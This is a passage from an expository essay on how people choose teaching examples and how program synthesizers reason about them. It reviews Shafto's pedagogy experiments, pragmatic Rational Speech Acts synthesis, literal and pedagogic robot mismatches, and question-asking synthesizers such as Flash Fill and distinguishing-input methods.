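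The equations can have several solutions, just as two different codes worked for milk and sugar, and the starting point determines which one the calculation reaches. For the shop that opens for two consecutive quarters, starting from random examples leaves the choice random, because every true example fits exactly two seasons and the teacher has no reason to prefer one example over another. "Open in Q1" therefore never comes to mean that the season starts in Q1. Anyone who reads it that way is relying on something else, such as a habit of naming the start of a period first.

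### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on people in three experiments. The first was a rectangle game with 73 students, 18 of whom began as teachers. The teachers saw a rectangle on a square board and clicked on points to help someone else find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. When teachers chose two points, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in its corners, after correcting for area, and 97% of the points outside were close to its edge. Random choice would have spread the points evenly.

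These 18 students and 26 others then saw two labelled points, supposedly from a teacher, and drew the rectangle they thought the teacher meant. When both points were labelled as inside the rectangle, they tended to draw it with the points in its corners. The remaining 29 students, who picked their own points without seeing the rectangle, showed no such tendency. When one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had just been teachers tended to put the inside point in a corner.

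The control group saw different points from the others, which weakens the comparison, but the second experiment avoided this problem. First, 28 students chose three of 27 cards, each showing a line of a different length, to teach somebody the range. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, whereas random draws would mostly have produced three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three cards and rated whether lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. Some were told that a teacher had chosen the cards, and others that the cards were a random sample. Within each group, some saw teachers' selections and others saw random ones. People generalised less widely if they believed that a teacher had chosen the cards, whether or not one had.

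In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned how three variables affect one another. If switching on the first variable turns on the other two, it might cause both directly (a common cause), or it might cause the second, which causes the third (a chain). A teacher with a chain in mind would do best to switch on the first variable and then the second, which would turn on only the third. A teacher who switches on the first variable twice therefore probably has a common cause in mind, and learners who believed that a teacher was helping them tended to draw this conclusion. The teachers' choices also matched the model closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

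The model describes what people conclude, but they may not go through its rounds of reasoning in their heads. In the first and third experiments, students' inferences as learners were closer to the model's predictions if they had just taught. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these students remembered which examples they had used for each rule, which would save them from working it out again.

### What children conclude from a demonstration

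In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested whether young children also learn from what a teacher leaves out. They built a toy with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked, a light, a pad that played notes and a mirror. An experimenter introduced the toy to each of 85 preschoolers in one of four ways, then left the child to play.

In the teaching condition, the experimenter promised to show how the toy worked and then made it squeak twice. In the interrupted condition, the experimenter did the same but then broke off to write something down. In the accidental condition, the experimenter claimed to have just found the toy and seemed to discover the squeak by chance. In the last condition, the experimenter showed the toy without making it squeak.

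| Condition | Time playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 119 seconds | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 seconds | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 133 seconds | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the same model. A helpful teacher who knew about other functions would have shown them, so a complete lesson with one function is evidence that the toy has no others. An interrupted lesson is much weaker evidence, because the teacher might have been about to show more. The interrupted condition is especially informative because the children in it saw exactly the same demonstration as those who got the complete lesson.

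A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, tested whether a lesson had the same effect on children who only watched it being given to someone else. Children who saw the experimenter teach another child found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 for children who were taught directly. Those who saw the experimenter teach their parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect another child to know about as little as they do, whereas a teacher might leave things out for an adult. They acknowledge that the children may instead have paid less attention to their parents.

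The effect doesn't appear in every setting. Zsoldos and Király (2025) conclude from their experiments that teaching does not necessarily limit preschoolers' exploration. In an online version of the toy task, children also didn't reason about the teacher as expected. Children can evidently draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, but it is less certain how often they do so outside tests in a museum.

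### Showing how to do something

People also change what they do when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 60 people move through a grid to one of three goals. Some earned money by reaching the goal, and others earned it if a partner who saw their moves, but didn't know the goal, did well on the task. For two of the goals, one way of approaching made the destination clearer. People who were showing used it on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing.

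In a second experiment, also with 60 people, some coloured tiles deducted points and others were safe. People demonstrating the task took detours across the safe colours and moved back and forth between them. On average, they revisited places 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people only doing the task.

Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded moves to a standard algorithm that infers a person's rewards from their actions. The algorithm assumed that everyone was just doing the task, yet it identified the rewards more accurately from people who were demonstrating the task than from people who were only doing it. A learner can therefore benefit from a teacher's help even if it takes the examples literally.

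Grid moves are demonstrations, which contain more than an input-output pair does. *Pedagogical learning* (2017), which is closer to programming by example, studies how people teach regular expressions (patterns for matching text) by giving strings that match or don't match. The strings came in clusters, which could greatly help a learner. A learner ignores these clusters if it treats every string as a separate random draw or disregards the order in which the strings arrive.

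### People don't always choose the most informative examples

Literal teaching theory predicts that two examples, one just on each side of the threshold, are enough to teach a rule with a single threshold. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), tested this by asking 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs of objects from least to most graspable, labelled them, and then held up as few as they thought the robot needed.

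Nobody followed this strategy or started with an object near the threshold. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. Fourteen people showed objects from both extremes and mostly worked inwards, another fourteen moved from one end towards the other, and three showed only graspable objects. Participants used about eight examples on average, although two would have been enough in theory. The robot wasn't actually learning, so the experiment couldn't measure how well these lessons would have worked.

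Khan and colleagues suggest that the teachers didn't expect the robot to know which feature mattered. It might have thought that the rule was about colour, for instance. In their analysis, each object has a graspability between 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and the learner picks at random from every single-feature rule that fits. If the first two examples have graspabilities a and b, with a above the threshold and b below it, the expected error rate is

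((a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c) / (2(a − b + c)),

where c is the sum of the differences between the two objects on all the irrelevant features. If c is 1, examples right at the threshold leave an error rate of 50%, no better than guessing, because nearly all the remaining rules are about irrelevant features. The two extremes reduce it to 37.5%. If there are no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the ranking reverses, with 25% for the extremes and almost zero for the examples at the threshold.

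This could explain why the students in the rectangle game chose points near the edge. They knew the learner was looking for a rectangle, so they had no irrelevant features to worry about. Shafto and colleagues add that examples close to a boundary are poor choices if the learner might have trouble telling them apart.

Like the robot's teachers, a spreadsheet user may well begin with an ordinary row. An efficient teacher would choose the row for John Maynard Keynes, but many users would probably see it as an odd case and leave it for later. A learner that assumed every user was efficient would then infer too much from the row's absence.

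### Natural pedagogy and its critics

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely believe that people are innately ready to learn from teaching. Their theory, natural pedagogy, emphasises ostensive signals such as eye contact, calling a baby's name and the sing-song speech adults use with babies. They argue that these signals lead infants to expect knowledge that applies beyond the present situation. In *Pedagogy Week*, Gergely cites studies in which infants interpreted the same action differently with and without these signals.

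Shafto and colleagues give the example of ten-month-olds who repeatedly see an adult hide a toy in container A. When the adult then puts it in container B, in plain view, infants often still search in A. They make this mistake much less often if the adult has not called their name or looked back and forth between them and the container. On Csibra and Gergely's account, infants who search in A have taken the game as a lesson that toys belong there. Shafto and colleagues consider this compatible with their own model, which concerns how a teacher chooses examples to convey something. The signals would affect the prior, which is what the infant expects the teacher to convey.

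Critics think the signals may simply attract attention. In *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014), Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after any action that strongly caught their attention, whether or not the adult was communicating with them. A further test, *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (2018), supported this result. A doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the replicability and specificity of evidence* (2020), found evidence that infants learn to follow a gaze because doing so rewards them. In *For the record*, Csibra and Senju defend the original view that infants follow a gaze because they expect the adult to communicate something.

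The gaze studies weaken one important part of the evidence for an innate system, but they have little bearing on preschoolers and adults. In Bonawitz and colleagues' experiments, children treated the interrupted lesson differently even though it included the signals, and they learned from a lesson the experimenter addressed to another child. So by that age, at least, the signals are neither sufficient nor necessary for the inference.

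### Does a learner have to use the selection?

The examples people choose convey more than the mapping from inputs to outputs, contrary to the third premise of the argument for examples. In the rectangle game, teachers conveyed information through where they placed their points, and learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points used that information. The choice of examples can also reveal what the teacher expects the learner to know, as it may have when the robot's teachers started far from the threshold.

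A learner may not need a detailed model of people to use this information. If Shafto and colleagues are right that people who have just taught rely on remembered examples, a learner could rely on a table of the examples teachers usually show for each rule. The results of Bonawitz and colleagues' second experiment are harder to reproduce with such a table, because the children's conclusions depended on what another learner was likely to know.

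A machine could also ignore how the teacher chose the examples and take each one literally. In the rectangle game, it would then need six particular points to be certain of the answer, two inside the rectangle and four just outside. A learner that assumes the teacher chose helpful points can make a good guess from two.

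## Synthesizers that ask why the user chose these examples

*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a synthesizer that assumes its user chose helpful examples. The idea comes from pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than a sentence literally states. For instance, someone who hears that some of the guests have left usually concludes that others are still there. In 2012, the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical model of such conclusions, called Rational Speech Acts (RSA), in which the listener considers what the speaker could have said instead.

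Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, explain the model with three cartoon faces. One is plain, one wears glasses, and one wears glasses and a hat. The speaker may say only "none", "glasses" or "hat". If the speaker says "glasses", two faces fit. The listener should prefer the one without a hat, because a speaker who meant the other would probably have said "hat".

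Pu and colleagues replace the faces with programs and the words with examples. If h is a program and D is the user's examples, the model has three steps:

L₀(h | D) ∝ 1 if h fits D, and 0 if it doesn't

S₁(D | h) ∝ L₀(h | D)

L₁(h | D) ∝ S₁(D | h)

L₀ is a literal learner that considers all consistent programs equally likely. S₁ is an imagined user, the speaker, who favours examples that would lead L₀ to the right program. L₁ is the pragmatic learner, which infers the program S₁ probably had in mind. With the faces, L₀ gives each of the two faces that fit "glasses" a probability of 1/2. S₁ always says "glasses" for the face with only glasses, but says it just 1/3 of the time for the face that also has a hat. L₁ therefore gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4.

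This is close to Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching, except that the calculation stops after one round. Vaithilingam and colleagues cite research suggesting that people don't reason beyond one round either.

### A line on four squares

Pu and colleagues work through a game in which a line fills one or more neighbouring squares in a row of four. There are ten possible lines, and each example shows whether one square is filled. Suppose the user says that square 2 is filled, and then square 3. Four lines fit these examples, and the literal learner gives each a probability of 25%. Most people would presumably guess that the line fills only those two squares.

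The pragmatic learner processes the examples in order. If the line fills squares 2 and 3, the user could truthfully start with any of four examples, each of which would leave six possible lines, so the chance of starting with "2 is filled" is 1/4. The user could then say "1 is empty", which would leave three lines, or "3 is filled" or "4 is empty", which would each leave four. The chance of "3 is filled" is therefore (1/4)/(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 3/10, and the product of the two chances is 0.075. The last column of the table shows each product divided by the sum of all four.

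| Squares in the line | Chance of "2 is filled" first | Chance of "3 is filled" next | Product | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 0.075 | 31% |
| 1 to 3 | 2/9 | 3/10 | 0.067 | 28% |
| 2 to 4 | 2/9 | 3/13 | 0.051 | 21% |
| 1 to 4 | 1/5 | 3/13 | 0.046 | 19% |

The line ending at the marked squares narrowly ranks first. Lines that reach square 4 rank lowest because a user who meant one of them could have given a better second example, "4 is filled", which would have left only two possibilities.

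The lines "1 to 3" and "2 to 4" are mirror images, but their probabilities differ. If the user had marked square 3 before square 2, the 28% and the 21% would swap. The learner therefore draws a conclusion from the order of the examples, and the user may not have thought about that order.

### The same calculation for a column of names

The four programs from earlier all turn "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R". Suppose the user could have typed the row for Rick Rashid, Ada Lovelace or John Maynard Keynes, and typed only the first. The three formulas then give a probability of 28% each to A, which takes the initial from the first word, and D, which takes it from the word before the last. B, which takes the initial from the last word, and C, which always writes "Rashid, R", get 22% each. B and C are less likely because either of the other two rows would have identified them, whereas only the Keynes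 row would have identified A or D.

A and D tie, and adding the Lovelace row wouldn't separate them. The Keynes row would have been equally useful for either program, so its absence counts equally against both. DAY and DONTH tie for the same reason, since a date after 2030 would have identified either one. Assuming that the user is helpful can therefore partly replace a prior, but it can't explain why people want A rather than D or determine which programs the learner should consider.

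### Tests with people

Pu and colleagues tested their synthesizer on patterns in a 7-by-7 grid, where each square holds a pebble or a red, green or blue chicken or pig. Programs in the synthesizer's language can draw 17,976 different patterns. An example is one symbol in its correct square. The researchers asked 55 people recruited online to convey ten patterns to each of two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic. Participants placed one symbol at a time and saw the robot's best guess after each. The results exclude seven people who failed a quiz on the instructions, leaving 48.

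On average, people used 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to communicate with. Several described marking the pattern's corners or boundary, much as teachers did in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game. With the literal robot, they also had to place pebbles around the outside to show where the pattern stopped.

The researchers also replaced the participants with the imagined user S₁. People did about as well as S₁ with the pragmatic robot, but needed significantly more symbols than S₁ with the literal one. Pu and colleagues suggest that people expect a listener to be pragmatic and have trouble when it isn't. S₁ did about equally well with both robots, so a few well-chosen symbols are enough for a literal learner too, but people tend not to choose them.

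Pu and colleagues also compared their pragmatic learner with one that had a hand-made prior favouring patterns with fewer animals, and then those with fewer kinds of animal. The pragmatic learner needed 3.34 examples on average, and the one with the prior needed 3.8. This is weak evidence that pragmatic reasoning can replace a prior, because the examples came from S₁, the user model on which the pragmatic learner is based.

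Vaithilingam and colleagues ran a more detailed study with regular expressions. Thirty people tried to convey expressions from a set of 350, each describing strings of zeros and ones. Half could give only strings that matched the expression, and the other half could also give strings that didn't.

| Examples allowed | Success with the literal synthesizer | Success with the pragmatic synthesizer |
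|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 29 of 60 tasks | 57 of 60 tasks |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 58 of 60 tasks | 59 of 60 tasks |

The pragmatic synthesizer also needed fewer examples than the literal one, 3.14 on average compared with 5.46, and 26 of the 30 participants preferred it. Some participants found it hard to think of non-matching strings. Five blamed themselves when the literal synthesizer kept returning the wrong expression, although all five had conveyed the same expression to the pragmatic one.

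The literal synthesizer was a weak baseline because it picked at random among the expressions that fit the examples, which always included "any string of zeros and ones". A learner using the size principle would have ranked that expression low. It would have needed to assume only that the examples were drawn at random from the matching strings, not that the user was trying to help. Some of the advantage with matching strings may therefore have little to do with reasoning about the user's intentions.

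### Making the calculation faster

The pragmatic learner has to consider what the user would have typed for every other program. A straightforward calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible examples times the square of the number of programs. For the grid patterns, that product is about 110 billion. Pu and colleagues used shortcuts to make this manageable, but a language like Flash Fill's has far more programs.

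In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) treat each choice in a grid program, such as its left edge or its colour rule, as independent of the others, so the learner can reason about a handful of options at a time. On the examples people had given the literal robot, a literal learner with this simplification did better than the exact one. Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that people may also think about a pattern one feature at a time.

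A second approach is to train a neural network on helpful examples. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) used one network to propose examples for a regular expression and another to guess the expression. In each round, they applied the RSA formulas to a small sample of proposals to pick the most helpful ones, then trained both networks on them. Eleven people tested the result with up to ten examples per expression. They succeeded 66.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% with a network trained on random examples. The success rate was 58.7% with a network trained further on examples people wrote for 400 expressions.

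In one task, the target was a 4 followed by at least two As. The user's strings also fitted a 4 followed by at least one A. The literal network returned this looser pattern, and the other network returned the target. Vaduguru and colleagues explain that a user who wanted to allow "4A" would have included it.

A third approach replaces the reasoning with a fixed ranking. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) simulated conversations between S₁ and L₁ and recorded how L₁ ranked the consistent programs after each example. They then looked for a single ranking that matched these records as closely as possible. In a test with eight people and 3,500 regular expressions, a synthesizer using such a ranking succeeded 93.75% of the time, while a literal one succeeded 65.63% of the time.

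They also replayed the examples that participants in the two earlier studies had given to the pragmatic synthesizers. This table shows how often each method found the target.

| Method | Grid patterns | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 15% | 13% |
| Ranking built by swapping pairs of programs | 50% | 68% |
| Ranking learned by a neural network | 87% | 28% |
| Full pragmatic calculation | 92% | 82% |

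The replay gives the full calculation an advantage, because participants chose their examples while watching its guesses. When Pu and colleagues instead replayed examples that people had given to a literal synthesizer, the literal synthesizer's score on grid patterns rose to 64%, compared with 75% for the full calculation. The gap on regular expressions remained large, with 28% for the literal synthesizer and 88% for the full calculation.

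Pu and colleagues prove that when the user gives only one example, a fixed ranking can order the consistent programs exactly as RSA does. The RSA calculation starts from a table with a row for each example and a column for each program, containing 1 if they fit and 0 if they don't. Every step multiplies a whole row or a whole column by some number, so each final entry is the original 1 or 0, times a number for the example, times a number for the program. For a given example, the entries for the consistent programs differ only in the program's number, which doesn't depend on the example. Sorting the programs by that number gives the fixed ranking.

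This fails when the user gives two examples. In the game with four squares, the learner prefers "1 to 3" over "2 to 4" if the user marks square 2 first, but prefers "2 to 4" if the user marks square 3 first, so no fixed ranking can match both preferences.

Researchers have since applied the idea to instructions in English. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, have a language model write ten programs for a request, then write the request that each program would best answer. Their method favours programs that match the original request distinctly better than the other candidates do. It did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Cao and colleagues also note that Schuster and others got negative results when they applied pragmatic reasoning to spreadsheets in 2024.

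### Is an imagined helpful user a human model?

S₁ gives the probability that a user would choose each example for each program, and the synthesizer's output depends on it. On a literal reading of Kumar and Garrabrant's term, S₁ is therefore a human model. Some related models are intended as human models. For example, the robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) interprets an action by simulating a "pedagogic human user" who expects to be working with a simpler robot.

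The case against is that nothing in S₁ is specific to people. It is calculated from the table of which examples fit which programs, and the 2020 synthesizer used no data about users. S₁ would be the same if the user were another machine. The proof about rankings strengthens this case. If the user gives one example, an engineer can replace S₁ with a ranked list of programs calculated beforehand, and the synthesizer will make the same choices.

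Deleting S₁ doesn't remove the assumption behind it, though, because the list's order still depends on what a helpful user would do. The assumption is human information at least in the sense that the designers chose it to suit people. Pu and colleagues point out that machines trained to communicate with each other can do so very efficiently by inventing codes that people can't understand. They preferred a convention that people could pick up quickly.

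S₁ seems best described as an extremely simple model of a human. It never overlooks a case or gets tired. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about manipulation hardly applies, because S₁ doesn't represent any mistakes that a machine could exploit.

Their concern about audits is slightly stronger. Suppose a user wants to allow "4A" but forgets to include it. A pragmatic synthesizer treats the omission as deliberate and excludes "4A". The user may well forget to test "4A" too, and so miss the error that the omission caused. A literal synthesizer might also exclude "4A", but the omission wouldn't make that more likely.

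The neural versions contain more information about people. Vaduguru and colleagues built their networks from ByT5, a model already trained on text, and trained them further on regular expressions based on requests in online forums. They also used examples that people had written for 40 expressions to choose which version of the network to keep. Cao and colleagues' method relies on what a language model has learned about how people phrase requests. Both methods make the same assumption as the 2020 synthesizer, but that synthesizer is a better test of whether the assumption alone requires knowledge of people.

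The 2020 synthesizer is compatible with the third premise of the argument for examples. It assumes that the user is helpful instead of learning this from the pairs, and everything it infers is about the target program. The problem is the argument's last step, that a machine instructed by examples needs no model of the human. The machine can work without one, but it will usually need more examples.

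### When the user isn't trying to teach

A pragmatic learner can go wrong if the user doesn't choose examples as helpfully as it expects. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this problem for robots that learn a person's objective by watching them act. A literal person simply pursues the objective, whereas a pedagogic person acts to reveal it. A robot is likewise called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it expects.

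In their example, a robot sees a person walk on the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use either surface, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. A robot that starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed lowers it to 1/3 if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If the person just happened to take the pavement, the robot that assumed a pedagogic person has ruled out something that may be true.

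Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two mismatches is never worse than the other. They rank the four combinations from best to worst:

1. pedagogic robot with a pedagogic person
2. literal robot with a pedagogic person
3. literal robot with a literal person
4. pedagogic robot with a literal person

Neighbouring combinations in the ranking may tie. The first is at least as good as the second because the pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does no worse with it than a literal person would. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person. The argument also covers programming by example if we replace the literal person with a user who picks true examples at random.

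They then tested both robots on data from Ho and colleagues' experiment, in which people crossed a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. The literal robot identified the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot, even when people were trying to teach. The difference for those people wasn't statistically significant, but the theory predicts that the pedagogic robot should have been more accurate.

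Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That still left the pedagogic robot ahead, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help.

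The pragmatic assumption helps when it is true of the teacher. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), the pragmatic learner identified the goal 69.2% of the time in one setting, compared with 49.6% for the literal learner. This was a lenient test, however, because both teacher and learner were artificial. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that simulated listeners in this kind of research never account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something.

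The results for synthesizers are more favourable than Milli and Dragan's, probably because the users' tasks were different. Someone crossing a grid has a reason to move even if nobody is watching. The participants in the synthesizer studies gave examples only to convey a program, and they could see the machine's guess and respond to it, so it was fairly safe to assume that they meant to be helpful.

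A spreadsheet user is often somewhere in between. Many people fill in the first two rows because they come first, and would have typed the same text if the software had no synthesizer. Their choice of rows isn't evidence about which program they want, so a learner that treats it as evidence is making a mistake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar error, in which a robot misjudges what the person could have chosen. A shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because a better, cheaper packet is out of sight. The robot assumes the shopper saw both and concludes that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot can conclude the opposite of what the person wants. In the column of names, if Rick Rashid's row was the only one on the screen, the user couldn't have chosen another, and each of the four programs should have stayed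 at 25%.

A pragmatic synthesizer has some protection against this because it still returns only programs that fit every example. If it wrongly excludes "4A", the user can correct the mistake by adding "4A" as an example. This helps a user who is watching the guesses, as the participants were, but not one who fills a long column without checking the results. A literal synthesizer can also go wrong in that case, since it may have chosen at random among many programs that fit.

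Literal synthesizers, which don't model the user, did moderately worse in these experiments. People needed about two or three more examples with them, but when people could also say what shouldn't match, they succeeded almost as often as with the pragmatic synthesizers. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. The results with S₁ offer some support for this, because they show that a user who understands a literal learner can instruct it with about as few symbols as a pragmatic learner needs.

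## When the machine chooses which inputs to ask about

If the machine picks each input and the user only fills in the output, the machine can't learn anything about the user from the choice of inputs. Having the machine choose is the most direct way to defend the third premise of the argument for examples, that the machine learns nothing about the user from the pairs beyond the mapping from inputs to outputs.

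The defence works completely under ideal conditions. Chan and Cotterell reason that because each of their machine's questions depends only on the answers so far, two people with the same target program would have exactly the same exchange with it. The exchange therefore can't reveal anything that distinguishes them. This assumes that both people know what they want, make no mistakes and let the machine choose the first input too.

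### Distinguishing inputs

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) uses machine-chosen inputs to synthesize programs without loops. The synthesizer finds a program that fits the examples so far, then looks for a second program that also fits but behaves differently on some input. That input is called a distinguishing input. The user gives the output for it, which rules out at least one of the two programs, and the search starts again. When no such second program exists, the synthesizer returns the first.

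Gulwani's *Synthesis From Examples* illustrates this with a program that should turn off the rightmost run of 1s in a five-bit string. The user starts with 01011, which should become 01000, and the synthesizer chooses the other six inputs. The last two columns show what two candidate programs would return. The & of two numbers has a 1 only where both numbers have a 1.

| Input | Output wanted | (x + 1) & (x − 1) | (x + 1) & x |
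|---|---|---|---|
| 01011 | 01000 | 01000 | 01000 |
| 00000 | 00000 | 00001 | 00000 |
| 00101 | 00100 | 00100 | 00100 |
| 01111 | 00000 | 00000 | 00000 |
| 00110 | 00000 | 00101 | 00110 |
| 01100 | 00000 | 01001 | 01100 |
| 01010 | 01000 | 01001 | 01010 |

Both candidates fit the user's example, but they differ on 00000, so the synthesizer asks about that string. The answer eliminates the first candidate, and a later answer about 00110 eliminates the second. Once the outputs for seven of the 32 possible strings are known, only one program in the language remains.

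The outputs can come from a program instead of a person. Jha and colleagues also used the method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does, and running the malware can supply those outputs.

Jha and Seshia add a final check that the last remaining program is correct, since the language may not contain the target (*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, 2015). They also relate this kind of synthesis to the teaching dimension. To be certain of the target, the machine needs a complete teaching set for it, so for the program that is hardest to teach, it needs at least as many examples as a teacher of a literal learner would.

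A machine that chooses its own inputs often needs many more examples than a teacher would give, because it doesn't know the target when it chooses. Suppose one of a thousand files is infected. A teacher can point to it with one example, but a machine that must ask about one file at a time needs about 500 questions on average. The machine needs far fewer questions when each answer can eliminate half the possibilities. For example, it can find where a new number belongs in a sorted list of 1,000 numbers with at most ten yes-or-no questions.

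### Questions about the user's own rows

Gulwani decided against using distinguishing inputs for spreadsheets. In the forum thread about phone numbers, the pattern ???-???-???? satisfied the user even though each question mark could be any character. A program that accepted only digits would have given the same result on every row. To distinguish the two programs, a synthesizer would have to ask the user about a string like "abc-def-ghij", and the answer wouldn't change any cell in the spreadsheet.

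QuickCode, the Flash Fill prototype, compares programs only on the rows in the spreadsheet. If all the programs consistent with the user's examples give the same output for a row, it fills in the cell. If the outputs differ, it fills in the highest-ranked one and highlights the cell. The user can then choose another output from a list or type one. If none of the programs gives an output, it writes "??".

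After the user types "Rashid, R", the four programs from earlier give four different outputs for John Maynard Keynes, so a synthesizer that worked this way would highlight that row. The user still chooses which highlighted cells to check, and an unhighlighted cell can also be wrong, like the phone number with the wrong area code.

Mayer and colleagues tested whether asking people direct questions helps them more than showing them the program. Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from text files after the user highlights a few examples. In one version, when the leading candidate programs gave different results, the tool asked the user which text to highlight. For a list of authors, it might offer "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither. Another version described the program in English and let the user replace parts of it. A third, basic version had neither feature.

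Twenty-nine people extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. They made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01) and took about as long. The evidence that the program view reduced errors was weaker (p = 0.06). When the questions were available, 93% of participants used them, but only 45% opened the program view. On average, participants rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness and the program view 4.2. More than 50 other people gave up partway, so these ratings come from the more patient users.

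The questions also seemed to make people more confident in their results (p = 0.07), but not more confident that the program would work on other files. That caution was reasonable, because the questions were only about the current file.

### The most informative question

A long column may have many rows on which programs disagree. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, show that finding the plan with the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so they choose one question at a time. Their rule is to ask about the input whose output is most uncertain. If p(y) is the total probability of the programs that would output y, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

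H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Since each program gives exactly one output per input, H is also the expected information gain about the target. Suppose A, B, C and D each have probability 1/4 after the row for Rick Rashid.

| Next question | Possible answers | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | "Lovelace, A" (1/2), "Lovelace, L" (1/4), "Rashid, R" (1/4) | 1.5 bits |
| John Maynard Keynes | "Keynes, J", "Keynes, K", "Keynes, M", "Rashid, R" (1/4 each) | 2 bits |

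The machine asks about Keynes, and each of the four possible answers leaves only one program. This single question separates A from D without any assumption about why people choose examples. The pragmatic learner couldn't separate them by reasoning about why the user had typed the Rashid row.

The machine can also ask about only part of an output. In *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017), for example, it may ask the user to confirm a single item in a list of results.

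### A limit on the number of questions

Python is too expressive for an exhaustive search for distinguishing inputs. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output, by a theorem that H. Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, ignores the result and returns 0. Q is equivalent to the program "return 0" exactly when P stops. A general test for equivalence would therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

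Chan and Cotterell compare programs from a language model on a finite sample of inputs, usually 64, and cut off any program that runs too long. Programs that give the same outputs on the whole sample form a class. The machine asks only about inputs in the sample, so each answer either keeps or eliminates a whole class. It keeps asking the question with the largest expected information gain until one class has more than half of the remaining weight.

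If the machine returns a program from the target's class, the earlier formula for random examples also bounds its error rate on other inputs from the same source. For a program with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, 64 sampled inputs give 95% confidence only that the error rate is at most 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 338 inputs, as before, but the machine can run the programs on all 338 and ask the user about only a few.

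Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on how many it has to ask about. Let p be the prior weight of the target's class, and suppose that p is at most 1/2. Suppose also that every answer is certain to carry at least γ bits of information, which means that no answer to any question has a probability above 2^(−γ). Then the number of questions T satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If p = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and γ = 1, then log₂(1/(2p)) is 19 and the limit is 20 questions. When no answer has a probability above 1/2, the correct answer eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the target's share at least doubles. After 19 questions it is at least 1/2, and a twentieth would take it past the stopping point.

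One bit per answer is a strict requirement, because the two answers to a yes-or-no question must then be equally likely. If the requirement is a quarter of a bit, one answer can have a probability of up to 84%, and the limit rises to 77 questions. The proof covers any method that chooses informative enough questions, but it assumes exact probabilities. In practice, the machine estimates them from programs it samples from the language model.

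### When the machine returns the wrong program

The limit doesn't guarantee that the machine stops at the right program. The machine returns a wrong class exactly when some class with more prior weight than the target's class fits every answer, because answers rule out classes but don't change the order of the rest.

In the earlier example of a language model that wrote 100 programs, A has three-quarters of the weight after the filter and D has one quarter. Since A has more than half, Chan and Cotterell's machine would return it without asking the user, even if the sample included Keynes. A user who wanted D would get the wrong program. Jha and colleagues' method would ask, because two programs still fit.

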